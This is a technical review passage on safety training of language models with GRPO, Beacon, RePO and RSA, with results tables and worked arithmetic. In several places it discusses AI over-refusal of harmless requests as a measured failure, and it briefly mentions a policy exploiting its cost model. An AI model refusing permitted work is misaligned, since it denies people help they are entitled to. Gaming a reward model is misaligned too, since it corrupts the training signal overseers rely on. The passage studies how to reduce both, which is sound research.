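The variance rule takes rollouts away from the prompt that most needs them. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the opposite approach by dividing 16 rollouts among four questions. For two of the questions, the first two rollouts receive different rewards, so those questions get no more. For each of the other two, the rewards would all have been equal after four rollouts, and these questions get five and seven. But *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives fewer rollouts to prompts that keep producing equal rewards, presumably because more would probably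 be wasted.

If every sampled response to a prompt is harmful, sampling more might find a safe one. If every response is a sound refusal, sampling more would mainly help to find a very rare failure, which is worth doing only if the failure would be serious. The spread of rewards doesn't distinguish these two cases, so a rule for deciding when to sample more should also use the average reward.

Extra rollouts help little when the policy almost never gives the desired response. *XRPO* (2025) notes that allocating rollouts by uncertainty neglects hard prompts stuck at zero reward. When a prompt has had no success, XRPO adds solved examples of similar tasks to the context, which serves much the same purpose as POPE's guided prefixes. A safety version might show the policy a careful partial answer to a related request before it attempts the new one.

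Dropping groups with equal rewards and sampling new prompts in their place also raises the share of informative groups, though it requires extra sampling. The balance between prompts stays the same as long as dropped prompts can be sampled again. A prompt that rarely produces a mixed group appears less often in the filtered batch, but each of its mixed groups accounts for more of that prompt's average gradient, and the two effects cancel.

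Removing prompts permanently is riskier. Gupta and colleagues dropped 2,607 requests because none of the 64 responses to each was harmful. A request that gets a harmful response 1% of the time would still get 64 harmless ones 53% of the time, so the filter probably removed many rare failures. They also dropped the five hardest requests in the set, because all 64 responses to each were harmful and there was no safe one to use as a target. They suggest that in future a safer model could write a response to such requests and the target model could then put it into its own words.

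Five requests out of 5,000 is a small loss, but the problem can be far larger in reasoning models. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train such models on harmful prompts, rewarding each response 0 or 1 for safety. In half the groups, all eight responses were unsafe, so a filter would have discarded the prompts on which the model most needed to improve.

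Keeping these groups can also do harm if training includes an entropy bonus, a reward for varied output. When all the responses to a prompt are unsafe and score the same, only the bonus and the penalty for drifting from the reference model still act on it. Chen and colleagues show that the best policy among those responses is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

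where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ is the weight on the penalty and $\lambda_H$ the weight on the bonus. With equal weights, two unsafe responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 move to 0.75 and 0.25. The policy explores, but only among unsafe responses. In their runs, the unsafe responses to difficult prompts grew more varied while remaining common.

### Responses from another source

If the policy never gives a good response, someone else has to supply one. Chen and colleagues do this in a method called Beacon, which adds a supervised loss on a stored safe response to the GRPO objective for each harmful prompt:

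$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the stored response, with $T$ tokens, and $\lambda$ is 1. This term has a gradient even if all eight sampled responses are unsafe. Beacon also pairs the best and worst responses in each group and drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in advantage.

To limit over-refusal, Beacon uses a different reward for responses to harmless prompts. This reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless refusal scores badly. Beacon also penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour, but only on these prompts.

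The stored responses come from *ThinkSafe* (2026), in which reasoning models generate their own safety training data. The table shows the average rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests the models refused.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 / 0.4% | 52.0 / 0.4% |
| GRPO | 20.0 / 2.0% | 13.0 / 25.6% |
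| ThinkSafe (supervised) | 5.6 / 1.2% | 24.9 / 1.6% |
| Beacon | 2.1 / 1.2% | 8.2 / 0.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, supervised training on self-generated examples accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. On the DeepSeek model, GRPO was safer than ThinkSafe but refused a quarter of the harmless requests, and Beacon did better than both. Three methods other researchers designed to handle equal rewards did no better than GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which suggests the policy needed an example of a safe response, not just a nonzero advantage.

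In the ablations, adding the stored responses without the special treatment of harmless prompts raised refusals of harmless requests from 10.2% to 14.4%. With that treatment as well, refusals were 1.2%. Removing only the stored responses from the full method raised the average error from 1.88% to 4.68%.

Other parts of the ablation are less convincing. Chen and colleagues credit the stored responses with doubling the share of safe rollouts from 24% to 50%, but the version without them also reached 50%. They also report an average error of 2.36% for the version with 14.4% refusals. If that figure averages four rates including refusals, as the main results do, it can't be below 3.6%, a quarter of 14.4%.

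Supervised training on stored responses also loses the protection that Eshuijs and colleagues attribute to on-policy sampling, because the data can include harmful text that the policy would almost never sample. Developers therefore have to check stored responses more carefully than rollouts, particularly for rare cases, where one bad example may make up a large share of the data.

Using stored responses in the policy gradient can make training unstable. Training has to weight each stored response by the importance-sampling ratio, which is the policy's probability of writing the response divided by the original author's. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens 10% less probability than the author did, the ratio is about 0.0000000007. If it gives each token 10% more, the ratio is about 190 million. Limiting the ratio for each token, as PPO does, prevents many of the extreme updates, but a good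 response that is very unlikely under the policy still has almost no influence. Beacon avoids the ratio by using a supervised loss.

A developer could also train a separate specialist model only on a rare kind of request, then distill it into the main model on the main model's own samples, as in the recipes Lambert describes. The specialist can supply a probability for every possible next token, so the main model gets a training signal even when all its responses would earn the same reward.

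The strength of that signal depends on the loss. Suppose the main model gives 0.1% probability to the word that would open a careful answer and 99.9% to one that opens a refusal, while the specialist gives the careful opening 90%. Minimising the KL divergence averaged over the main model's probabilities raises the careful opening's logit with a gradient of about 0.009. Averaging over the specialist's probabilities instead gives a gradient of about 0.9, roughly 100 times as large. The first loss still has the coupling problem because its gradient shrinks as the main model's probability for the rare word falls.

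Distillation doesn't remove the trade-offs either. A specialist trained only on harmful requests may refuse harmless ones that resemble them, so the developer has to choose which prompts to use it as the teacher for.

### Limiting harm on every prompt

All the remedies so far change the data, but developers can also change how the objective combines harm across prompts. Because Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, training can make a prompt less safe without exceeding the limit. Suppose two prompts start with costs of −2 and +2, where anything above zero is unsafe. If training moves them to −10 and +5, the average falls from 0 to −2.5, which is within the limit, even though the unsafe prompt has become less safe.

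In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety interference". It occurs between prompts and can occur without any conflict with helpfulness. When they ran Safe RLHF's algorithm, the number of unsafe responses rose during training.

Their method, RePO, counts only costs above zero:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y), 0)\big]$$

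As in ordinary RLHF, the objective also penalises drift from the starting model. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises whenever there are unsafe responses, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls. In the example, the average penalised cost rises from 1 to 2.5, so the second policy is now worse. RePO also doesn't reward lowering a safe response's cost from −1 to −10, which removes one incentive to replace acceptable answers with flat refusals.

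Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and compared it with Beaver, the model released with Safe RLHF, and with SACPO, which trains on preferences for helpfulness first and then for safety. They scored the responses with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF.

| Model | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Responses within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 44.0% |
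| SACPO | −0.04 | −0.69 | 75.9% |
| Beaver | −0.71 | −6.26 | 90.6% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −7.61 | 96.1% |

All three trained models meet the limit on average, but a quarter of SACPO's responses, a tenth of Beaver's and about 4% of RePO's exceed it. GPT-4 also preferred RePO's responses, so it is less likely that the policy had just learned to exploit the cost model. However, the helpfulness scores don't measure over-refusal, and a multiplier that never falls could well increase it.

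RePO's practical update works better when unsafe responses are rare than when safe ones are. It uses the cost signal only for unsafe responses and trains safe ones on helpfulness alone. Suppose the policy gives a safe response with probability $s$, and the baseline accurately predicts the average cost. In an ordinary policy gradient, safe responses supply a fraction $1-s$ of the push towards safety, because they differ most from the baseline when they are rare. Leaving out their cost signal therefore removes 1% of the push at $s = 0.99$, but 99% at $s = 0.01$. If the rare safe responses are also less helpful than the unsafe ones, training may even make them less likely.

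Counting only unsafe costs also treats many small violations like one large one. Suppose one response in 100 has a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1. RePO's penalised cost averages 0.5, the same as if half the responses had a cost of 1. Risk measures can distinguish the two cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5%, it is 9.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\mu}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\mu C}]$, includes every outcome but weights high costs exponentially. With $\mu = 0.1$, it is 8.7 in the first case.

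Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, use both measures in a method called RSA. It first trains a policy $\pi_r$ for helpfulness, and then trains for safety on stored pairs with the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(u - \alpha\beta\,[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]\big), \qquad D(y) = \sum_t \Phi_{z \sim \pi_r}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_r(z \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(z \mid s_t)}\right)$$

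$u$ is the usual DPO gap between the safer response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$, with $\pi_r$ as the reference. $s_t$ is the text before token $t$. $\Phi$ is the risk measure, and $\alpha$ sets its influence. Training treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant.

The risk measure in this loss applies to differences between the two policies' next-token probabilities, not to measured harm. The derivation connects these differences to cost, much as DPO connects them to reward, but the loss uses only stored pairs. Weighting the tail won't bring a rare harmful response into training if nothing in the pairs resembles it. RSA may limit drift from the helpful policy more than it limits the worst responses.

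Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that looked for a safety subspace) trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and compared RSA with SACPO and with released Safe RLHF models. DeepSeek-R1 scored answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. RSA had a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than the others, and its harmlessness scores varied less. But the test used only one response to each of the 83 red-teaming prompts, which is weak evidence about rare harm.

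They also tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on R-Judge, which measures how well a model recognises unsafe interactions. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe interactions flagged with the share of flags that are correct. The published rates are consistent with a test of 200 unsafe and 214 safe interactions. The last row shows what a model would score on such a test if it flagged everything.

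| Model | Unsafe interactions flagged | Safe interactions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 0% | 65.1% |

RSA with CVaR improved on SACPO by raising far fewer false alarms while flagging almost as many unsafe interactions. But its F1 score is less than 4 points above that of a model that doesn't distinguish safe from unsafe interactions. The test also only measures how well the model recognizes harm, so it doesn't show how often the model would produce harmful output itself.

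Applying a tail objective directly to rollouts would also make the updates noisier, because training on the worst 5% of 512 responses leaves only about 26 to estimate the gradient from. The worst-scoring responses would include many of the cost model's mistakes. If 0.5% of responses are harmful and the cost model gives equally high scores to another 2% that are harmless, four fifths of these high-scoring responses are harmless, and penalising those teaches the policy to refuse harmless requests.
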